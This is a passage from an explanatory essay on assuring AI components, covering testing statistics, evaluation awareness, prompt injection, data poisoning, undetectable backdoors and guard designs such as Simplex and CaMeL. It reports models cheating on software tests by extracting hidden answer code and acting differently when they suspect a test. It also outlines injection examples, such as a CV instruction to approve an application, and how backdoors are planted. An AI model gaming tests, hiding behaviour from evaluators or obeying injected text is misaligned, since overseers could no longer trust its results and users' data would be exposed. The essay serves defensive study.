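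If the network gives a new image 0.80 for "stop", 0.15 for "no entry" and 0.05 for "give way", the results are 0.20, 0.85 and 0.95, so the method returns "stop or no entry". The guarantee depends on the new image being of the same kind as the other 99. The result for its true label is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, in which case the set includes the true label. In general, with n examples and a permitted error rate of α, the cut-off is the result ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

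This works even if the network is poor, but a poor network produces larger sets. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a pedestrian ahead, a set containing both answers is always correct but gives the braking software no useful information.

"Of the same kind" stands for an assumption called exchangeability: every order of the 100 images is equally likely. This is slightly weaker than requiring independent draws from one distribution. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable, although each card affects which ones are left. The assumption fails if the new image has snow and none of the other 99 did. If the network handles snow badly, the snowy image is much more likely to land in the last ten places, and the 90% no longer holds. Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 that weighting the examples can restore the guarantee when the mix of inputs changes, provided that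 the developer knows how much more or less common each kind has become, which is the same information about unseen data that was missing in the first place.

The guarantee is also an average over all inputs. If 2% of pedestrians use wheelchairs, a method could include the right answer for only 45% of them and 91% of the others, and still achieve 90% overall. Conformal prediction also needs a lot of data to guarantee very low error rates. A permitted error rate of α requires at least 1/α − 1 labelled examples. With fewer, no result ranks high enough to serve as the cut-off, so the prediction set has to contain every label. An error rate of 10<sup>−9</sup> therefore requires about a billion labelled examples.

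### Running the same test many times

The rule of three assumes independent trials, so making n large by repeating the same prompts to a language model can mislead, as results from Google show. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 families of four closely related questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The top five were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated from these results how often a model would get a whole family right, with four tries at each of the four questions. The estimates for the top five averaged 86%.

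Some fall was inevitable, since one mistake in sixteen answers fails the family, but the fall was smaller than it would have been if mistakes were independent. If each answer had a separate 97% chance of being right, all sixteen would be right only 61% of the time. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries, which would give 70% by the same calculation, but it scored 92.4%. Its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Averaged over all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model missed on all six tries and half from questions that it missed only sometimes.

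If a model answers one question correctly 10,000 times, a tester learns a lot about that question but very little about others. The n in the rule of three should therefore be closer to the number of different questions than to the number of runs. Testing reworded versions of a question tells the tester more than one might expect. When one of the top 12 models made mistakes in a family of four versions, it usually made them all on one version and answered the other three correctly on every try.

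Different models' failures are not independent either. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. The models failed that version in 78 of 108 tries, and failed the other three versions a total of 11 times. A second model from another company is therefore a weaker check on the first than it appears.

These percentages are not error rates for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model on an earlier panel had failed. Individual human testers, working without calculators or other tools, answered 91% of the original questions correctly, which is below the top models' scores on single tries. But a company that puts a model inside an automatic process usually needs it to be right every time, which a score from single tries does not measure.

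### Models that recognise a test

Testers must also be able to tell success from failure. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found this hard with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often cheated on the software tasks in METR's test suite. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested in the same way, and the final measurement depended heavily on how METR treated those runs.

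More seriously, a component may behave differently because it is being tested. Until 2015, Volkswagen designed the software in its diesel cars to recognise the laboratory emissions test and reduce pollution only during it. Language models can recognise tests without being programmed to. In 96% of runs of one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

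This casts doubt on the assumption that tests are a sample of use, and better sampling may not fix the problem. In a made-up worst case, a model misbehaves in 5% of real situations but never when it suspects a test, and it suspects 96% of tests. It therefore misbehaves in only 0.2% of tests. A team that ran 300 tests would have a 55% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. If it saw none, it would report with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1%. Even if the team copied its test cases exactly from real use, something as small as an unrealistic file name could reveal to the model that it was being tested.

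A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility, however, and the evidence on how much behaviour changes is mixed. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. The company analysed the model's internal activity and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% or less for three other Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic published little about the direction or size of the effect, and without those, nobody can correct the test results for it.

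One small experiment did find a large effect. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the task included a line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The author calls the result very tentative because the work took a couple of days and this comparison used a single task.

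OpenAI researchers found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models reacted to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test raised its score substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose lowered its score. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly had the largest gaps. This may also explain peralice's result, because the added line gave the purpose of the test as well as its existence.

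A test can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is in use, and a tester who has only the test results cannot tell which. Evidence from real use can help. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, and with audits in which people look for bad behaviour. Comparing test results with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, works for decisions that models make thousands of times a day, but if a failure should happen at most once in a billion hours, there are no real cases to compare until it has occurred.

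## What can an attacker do to an AI component?

The failure rates that testers measure apply only when nobody is trying to cause a failure. An attacker looks for inputs that cause one and then sends only those, so a fault that would appear once in a billion random inputs can appear every time.

Conventional software has the same problem, and security engineers address it by structuring the system carefully rather than by relying on failure rates. They keep the part that enforces the rules small enough to examine thoroughly, as in the seL4 kernel. They define how other programs can interact with that part and reject any request that doesn't conform. They also separate code from data, so that user input cannot run as a command.

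Suppose a web page looks up customers in a database, and the programmer builds each query by pasting the customer's name between two apostrophes. A customer called O'Brien breaks the page, because the database treats the apostrophe in the name as the end of the name and tries to read the rest as part of the command. Attackers have exploited this mixing of code and data for nearly 30 years, in attacks called SQL injection. David C describes the remedy, the parameterised query, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. The programmer sends the command and the name separately, so the database never interprets the name as an instruction.

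AI components have little of this structure. Their behaviour depends on all of their weights, so there is no small core to examine. Their interface can require an image of 1,000 by 600 pixels, but it cannot define which images are safe to accept. Their behaviour also comes from training data, so whoever supplies that data partly determines what they do.

### Inputs chosen to cause errors

Accuracy is an average over the inputs a component receives, so very rare inputs hardly affect it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that tests a loan classifier on a random sample of applications. The test estimates accuracy on ordinary applicants well, but it will miss wrong decisions on rare inputs, and a fraudster needs only one such input to exploit the classifier.

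Some arithmetic shows how a classifier can withstand random noise and still fail on an image that looks unchanged. Suppose it takes 150,528 input values between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. A positive total means "stop sign". A person would hardly notice if every value changed by 2/255. If the values go up or down at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by about

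(2/255) × 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 0.03

If each value moves in whichever direction lowers the total, the effects add up to

(2/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 11.8

The chosen changes have nearly 400 times the effect of random ones, although they change no pixel by more than the random ones do. A tester could add random noise to a million photographs, see no errors, and learn nothing about the chosen changes. Deep networks are more complicated than this classifier, but small changes can add up the same way in them. Robustness proofs rule out such changes, but only within the small neighbourhoods that verifiers can handle.

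AI components in system software are also exposed to attack. Occasional packet losses made the congestion controller Sage very slow. An operator might consider such losses too unusual to worry about, but an attacker who can drop packets on the link can cause them at will.

### Instructions hidden in data

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker writes an instruction into something that a language model will read. David C's example is a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides an instruction to approve the application in their CV, and the model follows it as if it came from the recruiter. The attack is more serious when the model can use tools. An attacker could email a thousand inboxes at once with a hidden instruction for an agent to forward the user's private messages.

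No parser can prevent this the way parameterised queries prevent SQL injection, where the database's code ensures that a name is not treated as a command. The software around the model can put markers before and after the CV and stop candidates from forging them. But the recruiter's instructions and the CV still reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and any of those tokens can affect what it writes next. Developers train models to give marked text less authority, but whether a model does so for a particular CV depends on its weights.

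The recruiter wants the score to depend on the candidate's experience but not on any instructions the candidate writes in the CV, so blocking all influence from the CV would not work either. A verifier would need a specification that distinguishes experience from instructions in any text someone might write, and nobody has one, just as nobody has a specification of "pedestrian".

David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its special permissions. Programmers can usually fix a conventional confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks prompt injection may never have a complete remedy. Lists of forbidden phrases are especially weak because attackers can keep rewording their instructions. He advises designers to limit what the system can do once the model has been fooled, and suggests that a language model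 may be unsuitable where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, still put prompt injection first in its August 2026 list for language-model applications, although few incidents are known (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). The small number is only mildly reassuring, because SQL injection was known in the 1990s but peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected themselves.

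### How often injection succeeds

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks tuned to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Developers report much lower attack success rates for recent models. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. It resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks, which arrive in material that an agent reads. The other 2.87% succeeded, compared with 3.77% in August for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. These are rates per attempt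 in OpenAI's tests, not the chance that a customer suffers a breach. If each attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, an attacker would need 24 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, released with the model in September 2026, reports a test using 1,804 attacks that the security company Gray Swan had selected from public competitions because they worked on several models. Across 37 scenarios, an attacker with one attempt succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. The Fable 5.1 figures come from only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs.

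The other result comes from an automated attacker that trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then made 200 attempts at each scenario against newer models. The table shows the results with the models' reasoning turned on. "Probes" are an extra safeguard that checks material for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Attempts that succeeded, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
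|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 had beaten Opus 5 on the fixed set of attacks, but it did much worse here. Its successes were also unevenly spread. If every attempt had had a 2.05% chance, 200 attempts per scenario would have broken about 39 of the 40 scenarios instead of 18. Some scenarios were therefore much weaker than the average suggests, and an attacker would concentrate on those. However, the test deliberately favours the attacker. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually cannot practise on their target system, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

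A rate of this kind depends on the attacks as much as on the model. When Opus 5 came out, its rate on an earlier version of Gray Swan's set was 2.0% after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. On the September version, which had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, it was 4.8%. The article's title refers to a separate test in which no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Those scenarios are not a random sample of real attacks, but even if they were, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% by the rule of three.

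### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also interfere before the model exists, by adding text to its training data. Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. The attacker usually wants to plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so it passes ordinary tests.

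Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. For a model with 13 billion parameters, that would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the largest experiment so far. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 were enough (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

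The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, except for some of the smaller models, which they trained on half or twice as much. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and ran every combination three times. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish, so a successful attack would make the model write gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger.

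An attack counted as successful if perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. One likely reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples.

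Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data for two other backdoors. One made an existing model switch from English to German. The other, which they added while fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests, made the model comply with such requests when the trigger was present. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

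Gibberish is easy to produce and does little harm, and the largest model in the study is small by current standards. Researchers do not know whether 250 documents could plant a more complicated behaviour in a much larger model, or whether that behaviour would survive all later stages of training. But the result removes the main reason for thinking that size alone protects large models.

### Backdoors that an audit cannot find

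A dishonest developer has more options than someone who can only post documents on the web. In an example from Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, a bank hires an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company wants to sell a service that turns refusals into approvals by slightly changing the application, for example the last digits of the loan amount. The paper proves that the company can hide such a backdoor in two ways.

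The simpler way uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking the signatures. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier. If the small details of an application form a valid signature on the rest of it, the checker reverses the decision. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nearly all of modern cryptography makes the same assumption. Under that assumption, an auditor who can only submit applications and see the decisions has no practical way to find any application on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Seeing other people's doctored applications would not help the auditor make a new one. But an auditor who can read the weights might notice the signature checker, because this construction does not hide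 it.

The other construction withstands an auditor who can see everything, but it works only for certain simple networks. Such a network treats an application as a list of numbers x and decides according to the sign of

Σ w<sub>i</sub> cos(2π(g<sub>i</sub> · x + b<sub>i</sub>))

Here the numbers in g<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> are random, and training sets only the weights w<sub>i</sub>. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the bank's own data but rigs the random numbers. It picks a secret list of numbers s and chooses each g<sub>i</sub> so that g<sub>i</sub> · s is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an application shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. The sum therefore changes sign, and a refusal becomes an approval.

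To anyone who doesn't know s, the rigged numbers look like ordinary random ones. Telling the two apart would require solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers can't feasibly solve these lattice problems, and have built new encryption standards on them. If they are right, no efficient test can reveal whether the classifier has a backdoor, even if the auditor measures its accuracy, reads every weight, inspects the training data and checks that the company ran the right algorithm.

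The bank can prevent the attack by supplying the random numbers itself. If an attack comes to light, the bank can subtract the original application from the doctored version to find s, which reveals the backdoor. Robustness proofs help less. A proof for a particular application would rule out a backdoor that works through such a small change, but no efficient verifier can regularly find such proofs for these networks, because its successes would show which networks had no backdoor.

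The second theorem covers networks with a single hidden layer whose first set of weights stays random. Most networks adjust all their weights during training, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether the effect of tampering with the initial weights could survive this. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) studies undetectable backdoors in larger networks whose developer has deliberately obscured how they work.

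*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only poison the training data cannot hide a backdoor this well. If training on labelled examples installs a backdoor, the model has learned from those examples the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and recover the rule. Choosing a rule too hard for the defender to learn would not help the attacker, because the poisoned training would fail to learn it too.

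Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the rule was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. The result is of limited practical use because the defender needs examples of triggers. After an attack like the one Souly and colleagues simulated, only the attacker would have any until the backdoor was used.

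### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A little more training on clean data weakened the language-switching backdoor, but this precaution may not work against a dishonest developer. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that computes exactly the same function and does not change under gradient descent, the usual training method.

A defender can also add random noise to each input and average the outputs, so that a tiny change no longer matters. This works if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make the backdoor respond to larger changes.

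Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, take a different approach, which they compare to washing one's hands without checking for germs. They start from a 1980s method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers, wrapping round at a large limit as a clock does, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, a user picks a random number u and uses P to compute x + u, then y − u, then the sum of those two results. The u cancels out, so the answer should be x + y. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time (0.85<sup>3</sup>). If the user repeats this a few hundred times with different values of u, the most common answer is almost certainly right.

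The user queries P at random inputs, where it is usually right, instead of asking about x and y directly. An attacker who planted a wrong answer for that particular sum would therefore gain nothing. This turns good average accuracy into a guarantee for every input.

The method relies on the known structure of addition, which lets a user replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial of the inputs, or to a simple rule such as a shallow decision tree. The methods assume nothing about the model, so they work even if it contains a cryptographically undetectable backdoor. They do need the assumption about the task, and the paper proves that no method can work without assumptions of this kind. Nobody expects whether an image shows a pedestrian to be close to a linear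 function of its pixels, and the researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day protect practical models.

### Signatures and provenance records

Many companies use models that others have trained, sometimes after several further parties have modified them. Someone could tamper with the weights at each step. A publisher can reduce this risk by signing the model file with the same kind of digital signature described earlier. Anyone can then check that no website or intruder has replaced the weights since the publisher signed them. The signature doesn't show whether the weights were tampered with before that. For example, the bank's dishonest supplier could validly sign its backdoored classifier.

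A provenance record covers the earlier steps by listing the data, code and settings that produced a model, ideally with a cryptographic fingerprint of each. If someone discovers poisoned documents on a website, developers can look up which of their models were trained on them. But the record does not show that the documents are harmless, and a reviewer is unlikely to notice 250 bad ones among the millions used to train a language model.

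An auditor could also use the record to repeat the training and compare the weights. For conventional software, independent groups already compile the same source code and check that the resulting programs match bit for bit. Retraining a large model costs as much as training it the first time, and the weights will match only if the software fixes the order in which it adds numbers. A cryptographic proof that the training ran as stated would avoid the repetition, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that producing one takes considerably more work than the training itself.

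Neither check helps if the supplier rigged the random numbers, because repeating the training exactly would reproduce the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the client provide the numbers, that the supplier prove it drew them properly, or that several servers generate them together, which is safe as long as one server is honest. All of this assumes that the client knows exactly which training to run and lacks only the computers. The paper has no solution for a client, such as a bank, that pays for expertise and leaves the choice of data and method to the supplier.

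## Can a safe system be built around an unproven AI component?

For most AI components, engineers have no proof of the properties users care about, and tests are too weak for the strictest requirements. Engineers can still try to design the rest of the system so that a wrong output does no harm. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective. Engineers trust the AI component as little as possible and surround it with guards, which are simpler, better assured components that check or override it while the system runs. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this with the trustworthiness perspective, in which engineers try to gain confidence in the AI component itself through careful training, analysis and testing. Many designs fall between the two.

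Guards work best when conventional software can both detect the danger and prevent it. One of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect when the aircraft is about to leave, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back, however badly the AI component performs. Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a guard possible. A driverless shuttle bus needs sophisticated perception if it shares the road with pedestrians, but not if it runs on its own track.

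### The Simplex architecture

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend a long-established design for such guards, the Simplex architecture. It has four parts:

1. A learned controller runs the vehicle in normal use.
2. A fallback controller does much less, such as braking or hovering, but is simple enough to verify. Engineers prove that it keeps the vehicle safe from a certain set of states, which I will call recoverable.
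3. A monitor regularly checks whether the vehicle will still be in a recoverable state at the next check, whatever the learned controller does until then.
4. If the answer is no, a switch gives control to the fallback.

The switch has to happen well before the vehicle reaches the danger. Suppose a drone is flying towards the edge of its airspace at 15 metres per second. The learned controller can speed it up by at most 5 metres per second every second. The fallback can slow it down at the same rate, but takes 0.2 seconds to respond. If the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge until the next check, the drone may need this much room:

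| | Check every 0.1 s | Check every 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance before the next check, at full acceleration | 1.5 m | 17.5 m |
| Distance before the fallback responds | 3.1 m | 4 m |
| Stopping distance | 24 m | 40 m |
| Total | 29 m | 62 m |

A monitor that checks ten times a second must switch once the drone is less than 29 metres from the edge. If it waited until 10 metres, the drone would cross the edge at about 12 metres per second. A monitor that checks less often has to switch much earlier, which leaves more of the airspace unused.

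The safety proof is short. The drone starts in a recoverable state, and the monitor leaves the learned controller in charge only if every state the drone could reach by the next check is also recoverable. Otherwise, the fallback takes over while it can still stop the drone in time. The proof relies on the physical limits of the motors but assumes nothing else about what the learned controller does, so it would hold even if the network contained a backdoor.

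The proof depends on the drone's position estimate and on the model of its motion. If the estimate could be wrong by 5 metres, the monitor would have to switch 5 metres earlier, and a strong tailwind would lengthen the stopping distance. Some places lack a simple fallback. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a drone for inspecting underground mines, where satellite navigation does not work. If something fails, the drone has to retrace its path and land, so the fallback needs a reliable record of where it has been.

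For more complicated vehicles, the monitor can use reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the vehicle could reach within a given time. Designers can also use a shield, which rejects or changes individual actions without taking over completely. Similarly, Orca's design keeps its network within a factor of four of TCP Cubic's window. Some monitors need thresholds that no one can derive from a formal model, such as how uncertain a perception network may be before the fallback takes over. Zheng and colleagues suggest setting these by testing and stress that such thresholds are evidence, not formal guarantees.

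### Guarding a software agent

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025 (Debenedetti and colleagues), applies a similar idea to language-model agents. It limits what a prompt injection can do even if the injection fools a model. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes of the last meeting and email a summary to a colleague. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how the system would handle this:

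1. A "privileged" language model reads the user's request, but not the notes, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the notes, summarises them and sends the summary.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. To summarise the notes, the interpreter calls a second, "quarantined" language model that has no access to tools. The interpreter stores the summary as a value, and the privileged model never sees it.
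4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a security policy uses these records to allow or refuse the call.

If the notes contain a hidden instruction to forward all the user's mail, the quarantined model may follow it, but it can only write a strange summary, because the program has no step that forwards mail and nothing in the notes can add one.

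In tests on AgentDojo, the set of tasks and attacks mentioned earlier, CaMeL protected agents from attacks but reduced the number of harmless tasks they completed. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that, with the old model GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL cut the share of successful attacks from 31% to zero and the share of harmless tasks completed from 64% to 30%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, which completed 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but that it reduced usefulness the most on four of five models.

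CaMeL reduces task completion less when the model is stronger. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on professional tasks that require several agents to cooperate. Running CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The privileged model has to write the whole program before any tool returns a result, and models that are better at programming can anticipate more of what the tools might return.

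However, Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without security policies, so its only protection was the separation between the two models. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning the policies on halved CaMeL's usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with policies on 97 harmless tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. It completed 49. In another 22 the program ran but did the wrong thing, and the policies blocked most of the remaining 26. *ATrust* (November 2026) describes a defence that gives the agent more of the outside information it needs, one step at a time. It reports that 0.18% to 4.48% of attacks succeeded, and that defended agents completed more tasks than undefended ones in eight of ten settings.

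### What CaMeL does not stop

The attack rates of zero are limited evidence of security. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier evaluations mostly used attacks that make an agent do something the user never asked for. CaMeL prevents those attacks by design, but it does not prevent an attacker from supplying false information to a legitimate program. In the meeting example, this could make the summary wrong. If the program has several branches, false information can also determine which one runs.

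Foerster and colleagues studied this problem in agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model writes its program without access to the screen, so the program needs a branch for everything that might appear. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with 4 on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Many of the programs included a step to close any cookie notice, so an attacker could put a fake notice inside an advertisement. The agent, running the program exactly as written, would then click on the fake notice and open the attacker's website.

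CaMeL also has no proof that it tracks information completely, and Garby and colleagues found leaks. In a simplified version of one, a program sets a flag to "rich" and changes it only if the customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the flag stays unchanged, so the interpreter never marks it as secret. If a later step sends an email only when the flag is still "rich", the email reveals to the recipient that the balance is high. An attacker normally can't write the program, so this leak matters only if a legitimate program has that form. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with a machine-checked proof about information flow. On the banking tasks, it was about as useful as CaMeL without policies, and 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

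Some requirements concern the whole program rather than one tool call. For example, a security team may require that an agent that opens an incident ticket always resolve it or pass it to a specialist. CaMeL's policies can't express this rule because they check one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues add a step that checks the privileged model's program before it runs, using a model checker, which explores every path through a simplified version of the program. In their test, this step caught all seven unsafe programs, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The comparison favours their tool because they chose rules that CaMeL can't express.

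### A guard for a car has to see the road

The fake cookie notice works because CaMeL's program relies on a learned component to report what is on the screen. The same problem is more dangerous in self-driving cars, and Bloomfield and Rushby treat it as the main difficulty for guards. A guard can check each planned action against the perception network's list of nearby objects. But if the network leaves a pedestrian off the list, even a perfectly verified guard will let the car drive on.

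A guard that uses something simpler than the network, such as a radar connected to the brakes, covers only some hazards. A US study sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories, and tests of existing emergency braking systems found that they did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. In San Francisco, driverless taxis obstructed emergency crews dozens of times, often without hitting anything. The cause of an emergency may hardly matter in the last second, because the car can only brake or swerve, but the guard still has to choose the right response every time. Braking hard for every cardboard box would be dangerous in traffic.

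Bloomfield and Rushby suggest copying the design of nuclear power stations, which have a normal control system, a second system that keeps the plant within safe limits, and a shutdown system that engineers have assured to a very high standard. In a car, the first two could both use AI, with conventional emergency braking as the last resort. If the main system planned a path over a cardboard box, the emergency brakes would stop the car abruptly. The second system could detect an unidentified obstacle in time to change lanes. It does not need strong assurance, because its purpose is to make emergency braking rare enough to tolerate.

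The table shows how they assess some of the possible designs.

| Design | Assessment |
|---|---|
| AI perception and AI driving decisions, without a guard | Not assured |
| Conventional guard that relies on the AI component's picture of the road | Not assured, even if the guard is verified |
| Guard with its own AI perception and its own picture of the road | Not assured, since either picture could be wrong |
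| Two AI perception systems that contribute to one picture | Weakly assured |
| Backup guard that uses no AI, with or without the other measures | Assured, provided the backup covers the hazards and people can tolerate its interventions |

Designers can also narrow the conditions that each guard has to handle. Bloomfield and Rushby propose several backup guards, each for a small set of conditions that they call a micro-ODD (a very narrow operational design domain). In dense traffic, the backup might be a forward-looking radar with emergency braking. On a motorway, it might use a camera and conventional software to look further ahead and control the car's speed. Another component must reliably recognise which conditions apply. Bloomfield and Rushby think this task is simple enough to assure, which seems more plausible for recognising a motorway than for confirming that no pedestrians are nearby.

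### Why two channels may fail together

Using two different perception systems sounds like a strong protection. If each misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both miss the same person only once in a million. But some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, such as people in dark clothes at dusk, and that each system fails on 10% of those and never on the rest. Each then fails on 1 input in 1,000, as before. The chance that both fail is

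0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

This is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the rate expected if the systems failed independently. A third system of the same kind would reduce it to 1 in 100,000, rather than 1 in a billion.

More generally, if each system has a probability θ of failing on a particular input, and their failures are independent once the input is fixed, the chance that both fail is

(mean of θ)² + variance of θ

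In the example, the first term is 1 in a million and the second is 99 in a million. Joint failures therefore depend mostly on how unevenly the difficulty is spread, which the average failure rate does not measure. Even this calculation may be optimistic, because two networks that learned from similar data may fail on exactly the same hard inputs, and the second would then add nothing. Language models do share weaknesses. In the puzzle test described earlier, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version of a question.

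Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones, but they see no feasible way to validate that the systems fail independently at very low failure rates. Showing that joint failures happen less than once in a million inputs would take about three million inputs without a joint failure. They add that hard cases do not seem to run out as engineers study more of them.

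Combining the systems can also go wrong. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds, the lidar (a laser sensor) classified her as "other", a vehicle, a bicycle, "unknown" and a bicycle again. Because the classification kept changing, the software never worked out her path. Bloomfield and Rushby say that better methods of combining sensors have since replaced this one, but that nobody knows how to assure them.

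### Contracts between components

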